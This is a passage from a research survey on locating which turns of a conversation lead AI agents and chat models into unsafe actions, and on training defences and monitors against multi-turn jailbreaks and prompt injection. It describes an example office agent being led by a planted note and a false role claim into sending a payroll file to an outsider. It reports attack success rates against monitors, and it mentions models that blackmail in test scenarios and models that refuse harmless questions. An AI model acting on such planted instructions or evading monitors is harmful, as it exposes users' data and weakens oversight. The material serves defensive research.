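Agents have more opportunities to diverge. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. For one agent, at least one of five attempts succeeded on 52.9% of tasks, but all five succeeded on only 15.5%, so results were mixed on 37%. On any of those tasks, an edit could seem to have repaired a failure even if it had no effect.

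The remedy is to run both versions repeatedly and report the uncertainty. Suppose an investigator replays the office conversation ten times unchanged and ten times with one message neutralised. The agent sends the payroll file in 8 of the unchanged runs and 5 of the edited ones. The estimated effect is 0.3, and the usual 95% confidence interval is

0.3 ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/10 + 0.5 × 0.5/10) = 0.3 ± 0.40

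or −0.10 to 0.70. This formula is unreliable for small samples. A better method, which combines a Wilson interval for each of the two rates, gives −0.11 to 0.60.

The result is compatible both with the message having no effect and with it accounting for most of the risk. If the agent sent the file 65% of the time with or without the message, the number of sends in two sets of ten runs would still differ by three or more about 24% of the time. So the investigator shouldn't report either that the message contributed or that it didn't.

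The investigator can conclude that the message was not strictly necessary, because the agent sent the file five times without it. This assumes that the edit removed the message's influence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 80% to 50% in how often the agent sends the file, the investigator would need about 40 runs of each version.

Naming the decisive turn is harder than showing that a turn had some effect, because it requires comparing turns. Suppose neutralising turn 3 lowers the true failure rate to 40%, and neutralising turn 5 lowers it to 50%. With ten runs each, turn 3 looks more important 59% of the time, turn 5 does 25% of the time, and they tie in the rest. Two investigators could therefore easily name different turns even if neither made a mistake.

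### Identical inputs with different outputs

Setting the temperature to 0 makes the model choose its most probable next token every time, but the reply can still differ between runs. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server usually processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size can affect that order. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may change too. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this problem from random sampling, because fixing the random seed does not control which requests share a batch.

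*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which a small open model answered one prompt at temperature 0, alone and in four different batches. In a batch of 8 identical prompts, its reply diverged at the 58th token from the one it gave alone. In the other three batches, including one of 128 prompts, the reply was the same as when it ran alone.

Agents given identical prompts can diverge for the same reason. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) compares 60 pairs of tool-using runs on each of three models, with identical prompts at temperature 0. The two runs had the same length in 46, 32 and 31 of the 60 pairs, depending on the model. Bjarnason and colleagues found that temperature 0 did not make their agents' scores less variable.

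Specialised software can keep the calculation the same for every batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this produced identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs but cut the number of requests the server could handle by about 61.5%. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the results still depend on the type of processor. Investigators who use a hosted model control neither the batches nor the hardware, but they can alternate edited and unedited runs and compare the rates, so that changes in the service affect both versions about equally.

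### Replacements that do not fit the conversation

An edit can also mislead if the new text looks out of place. *Thought Branches* (2025) compares ways of changing a sentence in a model's written reasoning, in scenarios where the model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten replacements had almost no effect, and the model often ignored or quickly overwrote them. When the model generated the replacement itself, the effect was much larger for some sentences and sometimes eliminated the behaviour. An investigator who used only handwritten edits would have dismissed sentences that mattered.

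Edits to user messages may have the opposite problem and make a turn look more important than it was. Subramanian and colleagues replace a whole turn with one of four stock sentences that all ask the model to summarise or review the discussion. Early in a conversation there may be little to summarise, and later the request may interrupt the manipulation by changing the subject. Part of the measured effect could then come from the interruption rather than from removing the original turn.

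A better test would use several replacements that fit the conversation, such as ordinary requests written by a model that has read the earlier turns. Making the same kind of replacement at a turn that should not matter would show how much of the effect comes from interrupting the conversation. If the result changes with the wording of the replacement, the test has measured the effect of a particular replacement and not of the original turn.

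### The case for an executed counterfactual

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an agent's history for its behaviour should restore the agent to a saved point, change only the history it sees, and let it continue. They describe four kinds of change, which would look like this for the office agent:

- Correct an error in the history, such as the agent's statement that the user works in finance.
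- Keep the text identical but attribute it to another source, for example by presenting the planted note as a message from the user.
- Replace the history with neutral text of the same length and number of turns.
- Insert a known error, an outdated value or a summary into a run that did not contain one.

Their first experiment shows why counting failures in finished logs is not enough. They used 24,000 runs from a safety benchmark to examine which source of planted content most often leads to unsafe actions. Of 9,199 successful attacks in the tasks they could classify, 84.9% came through responses from online services, but 84.6% of all the classified tasks planted the content there. After adjusting for the type of attack and of harmful behaviour, the odds of success through online services were 1.15 times those through local files, memory and tool descriptions, with a 95% interval of 0.63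 to 2.02. Because this interval includes 1, the data don't show that either source is more dangerous.

The second experiment tested whether restoring a saved state reproduces the original run. It used a simulated tool environment, saved at 24 points and continued from each with a fixed script instead of a language model. Tool calls failed at random, at a rate of either 5% or 20%. Five restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points with the 5% failure rate and at 20 of the 24 with the 20% rate.

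The saved files were byte-for-byte identical to the originals, but they left out the position in the random number sequence that decided which tool calls would fail, so every copy restarted the sequence from the same wrong place. Saving and restoring that position removed all the differences. Rebuilding the state by repeating the recorded actions with the same seed also worked. Comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed the fault.

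The task's final result was the same in every run because the script retried failed calls until they succeeded. The experiment therefore shows that a replay can be unfaithful without anyone noticing, but not that this has led to a wrong attribution. A language model might change its plan in response to an extra tool failure, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test this.

### The proposed reporting standard

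For a claim that something in the history caused a failure, the standard asks for:

1. **Evidence from an intervention.** The investigator continues the agent from a saved state with the suspected item removed, replaced or attributed to another source. They repeat these runs unless they have shown that replay is exact.
2. **Validation of any shortcut.** A method that estimates the effect without running the agent is acceptable only after tests on representative cases in which someone did make the change. The report must include how well calibrated the estimates are and how uncertain.
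3. **A measured check of the replay.** The investigator compares a restored run with an unedited one, on the same system and provider as in the study. For a claim about one particular run, the two must match exactly under the same randomness. For a claim about a failure rate, repeated runs must agree on a named measure, within a margin set in advance.
4. **A test of the check itself.** The investigator shows that the comparison would have detected a difference if there had been one.

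An attribution that doesn't meet the standard may still be correct, but nobody has verified it by intervention. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measured check of this kind in any of the replay methods they discuss, including DoVer, Causal Agent Replay and Who&When Pro. Their own two experiments don't apply the standard either.

The standard is easier to meet for chats than for agents, because the state of a chat is little more than its text. Subramanian and colleagues discard inexact replays, which is close to the exact check but limits their results to conversations that replay exactly. For an agent, the investigator also has to restore files, databases and anything the tools keep in memory. In one simulated environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that the program silently ignored a restored database until they cleared an older copy from its memory. If a tool acts on an outside system that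 nobody can reset, the investigator can replace the tool with an imitation, but the result then depends on how closely the imitation matches the real tool's behavior.

Exact replay may be impossible with a hosted model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model run by another company, and none of the four replies they could compare matched. A model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 replies. When exact replay is impossible, an investigator can still estimate how much a turn changes the failure rate, but cannot establish what would have happened in the one run that failed if that turn had been different.

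## What training should correct: one turn or the whole conversation

Once developers have located the turn that led to an unsafe action, they can train the model on a better reply at that point or penalise the reply it gave. Training changes only what the model does, so if the decisive turn was a user's message, developers have to correct the model's reply to that message or a later reply that relied on the message.

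The three views imply different corrections. If one step is decisive, developers should correct only the reply at that step, and the office agent might learn to check the recipient before sending a file. If a small set of turns is enough to cause the failure, they should correct the reply at each of those turns, and the agent might also learn to verify role claims and disregard instructions in files. If the failure builds up over the conversation, no single reply is at fault, and they should train on whole conversations so that the model learns to notice where a conversation is heading. The agent might then learn to judge the request for "the usual pack" in light of everything before it.

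Developers can decide how much of the conversation the model processes before it acts separately from which replies the training corrects, but these recommendations conflate the two choices. For example, a model can process fifty turns and be corrected at only one of them. Several of the methods below work this way, so their results rarely support one view clearly over the other.

### Sharing the blame among five turns

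In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a reward or penalty for the result. Credit assignment means deciding how much of that reward or penalty each step, here each reply, should receive. A reply's share determines how much more or less likely the model becomes to repeat it.

Suppose the office agent goes through the following five turns, and sends the payroll file in 90% of replays:

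1. The user asks how the shared folders are organised, and the agent explains.
2. The user claims to work in finance, and the agent accepts this.
3. The user asks for the holiday calendar, and the agent finds it.
4. The user asks for a list of contacts, and the agent copies the outside "auditor" from a planted note.
5. The user asks for "the usual pack", and the agent sends the file.

The table gives a leave-one-out result for each turn, and its last three columns show how three rules would divide a total penalty of 1.

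| Turn | File sent without this turn | Leave-one-out effect | Equal credit | Final-turn credit | Weighted by leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 90% | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 30% | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0% | 0.9 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.50 |

Equal credit penalizes explaining the folders as much as sending the file. Over many varied conversations, the unfair penalty mostly cancels out, because the same harmless replies also earn rewards in conversations that end well. With only a few conversations, the agent may become reluctant to answer ordinary questions.

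Final-turn credit avoids that problem, but the agent remains just as willing to accept an unverified role claim or copy a contact from a planted note, so preventing harm depends entirely on the last reply. Weighting each turn by its leave-one-out effect, divided by the sum of the effects (1.8), corrects turns 2 and 4 without penalizing the harmless replies.

Leave-one-out weights miss interchangeable turns. If the user had claimed the finance role twice, neither reply would receive a penalty, and the agent would go on accepting such claims. But the weights are not biased towards the single-step view, because turns that contribute equally receive equal penalties.

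### Correcting the turns that prepare an attack

*Not All Turns Matter* applies leave-one-out to attacks on chat models and reuses the results to train a defence. (Its method and an unrelated defence described below are both called TRACE. From here on, the name refers only to the unrelated defence.) The method replaces one earlier exchange with a note that a round of dialogue is missing, keeps the attacker's last message, and has the target model answer it again. If the new answer is no longer harmful, the replaced exchange counts as attack-critical.

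In successful attacks, 47.1% of the exchanges before the last one were critical, meaning that removing any one of them made the attack fail. In failed attacks, removing one exchange made the final answer harmful 5.9% of the time, so a few exchanges had been preventing a harmful answer.

The researchers caution that these scores are approximate. Exchanges interact strongly, and removing one while keeping the last message can produce a conversation unlike those the model normally receives. They treat leave-one-out as a useful indication of what a turn contributed, not a measurement of its causal effect. Their evidence that it is useful is indirect: attacking models trained with the scores succeed more often. The method also regenerates only the final answer, so it misses any influence an early exchange had on that answer through the replies in between.

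To build the defence, they attacked a model with 5,000 harmful requests, and 4,464 of the attacks succeeded. They used leave-one-out to find 2,528 critical exchanges before the final turn. At least 43% of the successful attacks therefore had no such exchange, in some cases probably because the attack ended within a turn or two.

The researchers then sorted the turns into two groups and had a model rewrite the replies differently in each:

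- **Latent-risk turns** are critical exchanges in which the reply was harmless by itself. The rewritten reply still answers the question, but it leaves out details that would make later misuse easier and limits the answer to legitimate uses.
- **Direct-harm turns** are the final turns of the attacks, plus a small number of earlier replies that were already harmful. The rewritten reply refuses, briefly explains the risk and, where appropriate, offers a safe alternative.

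They trained the model on pairs of original and rewritten replies with direct preference optimisation, which minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ Δ(rewritten reply) − Δ(original reply) ] )

Here Δ is the change in a reply's log-probability since training began, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the model shifts towards the rewritten reply and away from the original.

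The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first four rows are attack success rates, and the last three are scores on tests of general ability.

| | Original model | Trained on direct-harm turns only | Trained on both kinds of turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 47.2% | 17.6% | 15.7% |
| MUSE-A | 51.6% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| The paper's own attack | 87.8% | 10.1% | 9.4% |
| Average of the three attacks | 62.2% | 9.6% | 9.0% |
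| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.3% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.2% | 32.0% | 35.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the direct-harm turns. Adding the intermediate turns lowered average attack success by only 0.6 points. The percentages are consistent with 159 requests per attack, which would mean 43 successes instead of 46 in 477 attempts. That difference could easily be chance, and so could the 3.6-point gain on GPQA, which has 448 questions in its main set.

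The researchers attribute the gain to earlier intervention, but the model trained on both kinds of turn also had about 2,250 (47%) more training examples. They did not train a version on the same number of randomly chosen turns, so the experiment cannot show that locating the critical turns helped.

This is the most direct evidence on whether to correct intermediate turns, and it gives little reason to do so. However, correcting the final turn had already stopped most of these attacks, which left little room for improvement. Intermediate turns may matter more where no single reply is harmful, as in STAC's chains of harmless tool calls.

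### Blocking at the turn that completes the harm

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate monitor to intervene at the right turn. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor, TurnGate, from a 4-billion-parameter model. It reads the conversation so far, the new message and the chat model's proposed reply, then either lets the reply through or replaces it with a refusal.

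The right turn to block is the first one at which the user would have enough information to achieve a harmful goal g:

t* = min { t : the conversation up to and including reply t is sufficient for g }

If the conversation never reaches that point, t* is infinite and the monitor should never block. Two conversations with identical user messages can have different values of t*, because one model may give details where another stays general.

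The definition picks out a single turn, t*, but this is consistent with the cumulative view because the reply at t* is dangerous only in combination with what the user already has. That turn is the last chance to prevent the harm, and the failure may have begun much earlier.

The training data contain 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. The harmless ones use similar technical language, and an automated evaluator determines t* in the harmful ones. Shen, Wei and colleagues compared four ways of training the same small model:

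| Training | Harmless conversations blocked | Harmful: blocked at t* | Harmful: blocked too early | Harmful: missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per conversation | 39.1% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 0.568 |
| One label per turn, equally weighted | 7.0% | 16.3% | 9.8% | 73.8% | 0.361 |
| One label per turn, weighted by the cost of a mistake | 16.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 0.610 |
| TurnGate (adds reinforcement learning) | 16.6% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 0.699 |

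F1 here combines the share of harmless conversations that are not blocked with a score for the harmful ones. A block at t* scores 1, an earlier block at turn t scores t/t*, and a miss scores 0.

In the results of Shen, Wei and colleagues, training on whole-conversation labels clearly beat training on equally weighted turn labels overall, although they write that it consistently did worse than the turn-level methods. Equal weighting made the monitor far too permissive, probably because most turns should be allowed, so it learned to allow almost everything. Turn labels did better than whole-conversation labels only when mistakes at t* counted for more.

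The monitor trained on whole-conversation labels, by contrast, missed few attacks but interrupted four in ten harmless conversations. These labels don't show when the danger arose, so they don't train the monitor to wait before interrupting.

Even TurnGate found the exact turn in fewer than half of the harmful conversations. On average, it blocked about one turn away from t*. An automated attacker that could change course after each refusal succeeded against it in 26% of cases when allowed the fewest attempts and in almost 68% when allowed the most.

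### How far back a reward needs to reach

During reinforcement learning, TurnGate receives a reward or penalty r at every turn. It is rewarded for letting a reply through before t* and for blocking at t*, and it loses reward for blocking too early, missing t* or interrupting a harmless conversation. The training credits each decision with its own reward and with every later one:

A_i = r_i + r_{i+1} + … + r_T

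Wei and colleagues tested whether the later rewards matter. They trained eight versions of the monitor from the same starting point and changed only K, the number of later turns whose rewards count towards a decision. With K = 0, only the decision's own reward counts.

Including later rewards made little difference to F1 when Wei and colleagues chose each version's threshold on separate validation conversations. F1 was 0.661 with the current reward alone (K = 0) and 0.664 with all later rewards. Longer windows generally gave better results at TurnGate's usual threshold, which blocks a reply at a score of 0.5, but the versions' scores were not on the same scale. The best threshold was 0.34 for K = 0 and 0.46 for the version with all later rewards.

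They also measured the chance that a randomly chosen harm-enabling turn scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless or earlier turn, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It was 0.810 with the current reward alone and 0.809 with all later rewards. Long-range rewards therefore seem to have shifted the scores without making the monitor better at telling the turns apart.

Every version of the monitor read the full history at every turn, both in training and in use, so this doesn't show that the monitor can ignore the earlier conversation. Training can score each turn separately even when the monitor uses the whole conversation so far to judge it.

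The rewards also depend on the history. The monitor's reward for blocking at turn 4 depends on whether turn 4 is t*, which the evaluator decided by considering everything the user had learned by then. Most of the credit assignment had therefore already happened during labeling. If the only reward had come at the end of the conversation, the version with K = 0 would have learned nothing from its earlier decisions.

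The result may also not carry over to agents because Wei and colleagues trained on recorded conversations, in which the monitor's decisions could not change what came next. If an agent accepts a role claim at turn 2, that may change what the user asks for at turn 5, and a later reward may then be the only sign that accepting the claim was a mistake.

Finding out whether history matters would require hiding it, for example by training and running a monitor on only the latest turn. (The effective-horizon experiments did remove early messages, but from what the target model read, not from what a monitor read.)

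*HRGuard* (2026), which describes a gate against relationship manipulation, comes somewhat closer. It compares blocking on the current turn's risk score with blocking on a cumulative score. The two rules gave almost identical results because the attackers' individual turns already scored well above the threshold. The comparison applied each rule to existing scores without re-running the conversations. It also cannot show how the rules would perform on attacks whose individual turns look harmless.

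### Training models to read the whole trajectory

For attacks of that kind, a model or monitor has to connect what happens in different turns. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, whose experiments pointed to an attack's organisation rather than its length, recommend that monitors keep links between their observations. They also recommend reporting in evaluations how much a monitor could observe and when the harmful aim first became identifiable.

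*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trains a chat model to assess the conversation before every reply. The model lists signs of manipulation, such as appeals to authority or gradual escalation. It then makes the best case for both an innocent and a hostile reading of the user's intent, and scores how plausible each is. The resulting risk score, from 1 to 5, determines whether the model answers fully, answers with caution or declines.

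Miah and colleagues trained TRACE on 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. TRACE reads the whole history, but they made a separate training example for each turn, with an assessment and a suitable reply for that point.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the training cut the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks from 74.9% to 14.5%, compared with 31.4% under the best existing defence. For the five attacks that supplied training conversations, the average fell from 79.0% to 12.5%. It fell from 64.6% to 19.6% for the two that did not, so much but not all of the protection carried over to unfamiliar attacks. On Qwen3-8B, the same training cut the average success rate from 77.0% to 13.8%.

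The improvement from TRACE may not come entirely from reading the history, because TRACE also helped against single-message attacks, which have no history. On Llama, it cut the success rate of one such attack within ten attempts from 90.8% to 38.3%. Training a version that receives only the latest message would show how much of the improvement depends on the earlier turns.

Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, leave the chat model unchanged and add a small moderator called STREAM. The moderator reads the dialogue and, if it detects a hostile aim, attaches a warning to the user's message. They trained it on 2,177 dialogues that people had labelled turn by turn.

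With GPT-4.1 as the target, STREAM reduced average attack success from 83.3% to 40.7%. (The headline reduction of 51.2% is relative.) Given the same dialogues, the same small model without this training reduced it only to 79.3%, so access to the whole conversation was not enough, as in the STAC tests.

STREAM reduced Crescendo's success rate from 88% to 18%, but another attack, X-Teaming, still succeeded 90% of the time. GPT-4.1's MMLU score also fell from 91.3% to 87.2%, a loss that Kuo and colleagues play down when they call the model's capabilities comparable.

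In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) propose ReDiR, a method for agents that use tools. They record an attack up to the user's final message, then give the same model the entire harmful task as one explicit request. The model often recognises the danger in this form, so they keep a response in which it safely stops. They then train an encoder, a lightly adapted copy of the model, to produce a signal that leads the original model to the same safe response when the task arrives in pieces.

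Before each action, ReDiR's encoder compresses the trajectory into eight vectors and adds them to the model's input. Safety training corrects the model only at the final turn, even though the vectors draw on the whole trajectory. ReDiR shows that the model's input and the turns that training corrects can be chosen separately.

ReDiR reduced attack success on MT-AgentRisk from 48–66% to 0–8%, depending on the model. The best competing method reduced it to 20–34%. Although ReDiR learned from 55 file-system tasks, attack success also stayed below 7% on eight other kinds of tool.

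The improvement was much smaller on AgentDojo, where the harmful instructions come in tool outputs instead of user messages. Attack success rates on the three models fell from 20.7% to 13.1%, from 17.1% to 11.8% and from 4.1% to 3.5%. ReDiR transferred better to new tools than to a new kind of attack. An office agent trained this way might become more careful about the user's requests but remain nearly as vulnerable to the planted note.

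### Refusing harmless early turns

Attackers often open with questions that honest users also ask. If training penalises every reply in a failed conversation, the model may learn to refuse those questions. Because attacks are rare, even a low rate of wrongful blocks can interrupt more honest users than attackers. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, a monitor that stopped 82% of attacks, as TurnGate did in its main test, but wrongly blocked 1% of harmless conversations would interrupt about 12 honest users for every attack it stopped. TurnGate's error rate of 16.6% was measured on harmless conversations designed to resemble attacks, so its rate on ordinary traffic should be much lower.

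The rewrites for latent-risk turns are appealing because an honest user loses less from a narrower answer than from a refusal. But the model that wrote them had access to the attacker's goal, and the trained model has to respond without it, so it may give a more restricted answer to everyone who asks the same question. *Not All Turns Matter* reports that its defence avoids unnecessary refusals, but the ability tests in its comparison are exam questions, not harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

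Miah and colleagues tested such requests, and TRACE fully answered 93.3% of them on average, almost the same as the original model. The best existing defence answered only 53.1%. During attacks, TRACE answered fully in 97% of first turns and declined in 76% of seventh turns, so it did not get its results by refusing from the start. However, the refusal tests used only single prompts. An honest conversation that gradually moves towards a sensitive subject is a harder case because it can look like escalation.

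### Fixes that fit only the tested attack

A model can also learn to resist the particular attacks in its training data without becoming safer in general. *Not All Turns Matter* compares two older defences that show this pattern. SafeMT uses conversations from ActorAttack to teach the model to refuse at the first turn where it begins to produce harmful content. It reduced ActorAttack's success rate to 3.1%, but the paper's own attack succeeded 28.3% of the time. MUSE-D, which trains on conversations from MUSE-A, reduced that attack's success rate to 6.3%, but the paper's own attack succeeded 50.9% of the time.

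Although SafeMT corrects a sensibly chosen turn, it made the model more vulnerable to one set of single-message attacks, whose success rate rose from 36.4% to 41.8%.

TurnGate also did worse outside its training domain, even with precise turn labels. When trained only on chemistry conversations, it missed 50% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 21% when trained on cybersecurity conversations. But it reduced attack success in 10 of 12 categories from other benchmarks, so some of what it learned was more general.

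Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) gives a related warning from experiments on older Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better. Its own misbehaviour on the test fell almost to zero, although the training situations were very different from those in the test. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped.

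These experiments did not involve multi-turn manipulation, so they cannot show which turns to correct. But training an agent on a rewritten version of the decisive reply in a recorded attack also means training it on cases like the test. The office agent might learn to distrust notes that mention an auditor but still obey one that mentions a new supplier. A precise correction can leave the underlying weakness in place, much as DDOR's targeted edits left other triggers in a prompt. Checking whether the weakness remains requires separate audits or attacks of a kind that supplied no training data.

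### Repairing the same failures in different places

None of these studies repairs the same failures in different places and then tests the resulting models on new attacks. Such an experiment would need at least three versions of the training data: one that corrects the turn replay identified, one that corrects a randomly chosen turn, and one that spreads the corrections across the conversation. A version that corrects only the final turn would also be useful, because correcting that turn accounted for nearly all of the improvement in *Not All Turns Matter*.

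Each version should contain the same number of corrected replies, written by the same model under the same instructions. Otherwise a version could do better because it had more or better examples. The random version matters because extra safe replies may make a model more cautious wherever they appear. Only an advantage over that version would show that locating the turn had helped.

The test would need attack methods that supplied no training data, as well as harmless conversations that move towards sensitive subjects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attack success rates of 10% and 7%, researchers would need about 1,350 attacks on each model, nearly three times the 477 that *Not All Turns Matter* appears to have used in its comparison. They would also have to repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same data can produce different models.

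If one turn or a few turns cause the failure, correcting those turns should protect the model better than correcting random ones, with fewer refusals of harmless requests. If failures build up over many turns, spreading corrections across the conversation should work better than correcting one turn. Correcting only the final turn might work as well as either, provided the model reads the whole conversation. In that case, developers would not need to locate the earlier turns before training, though locating them would still help investigators explain a failure.
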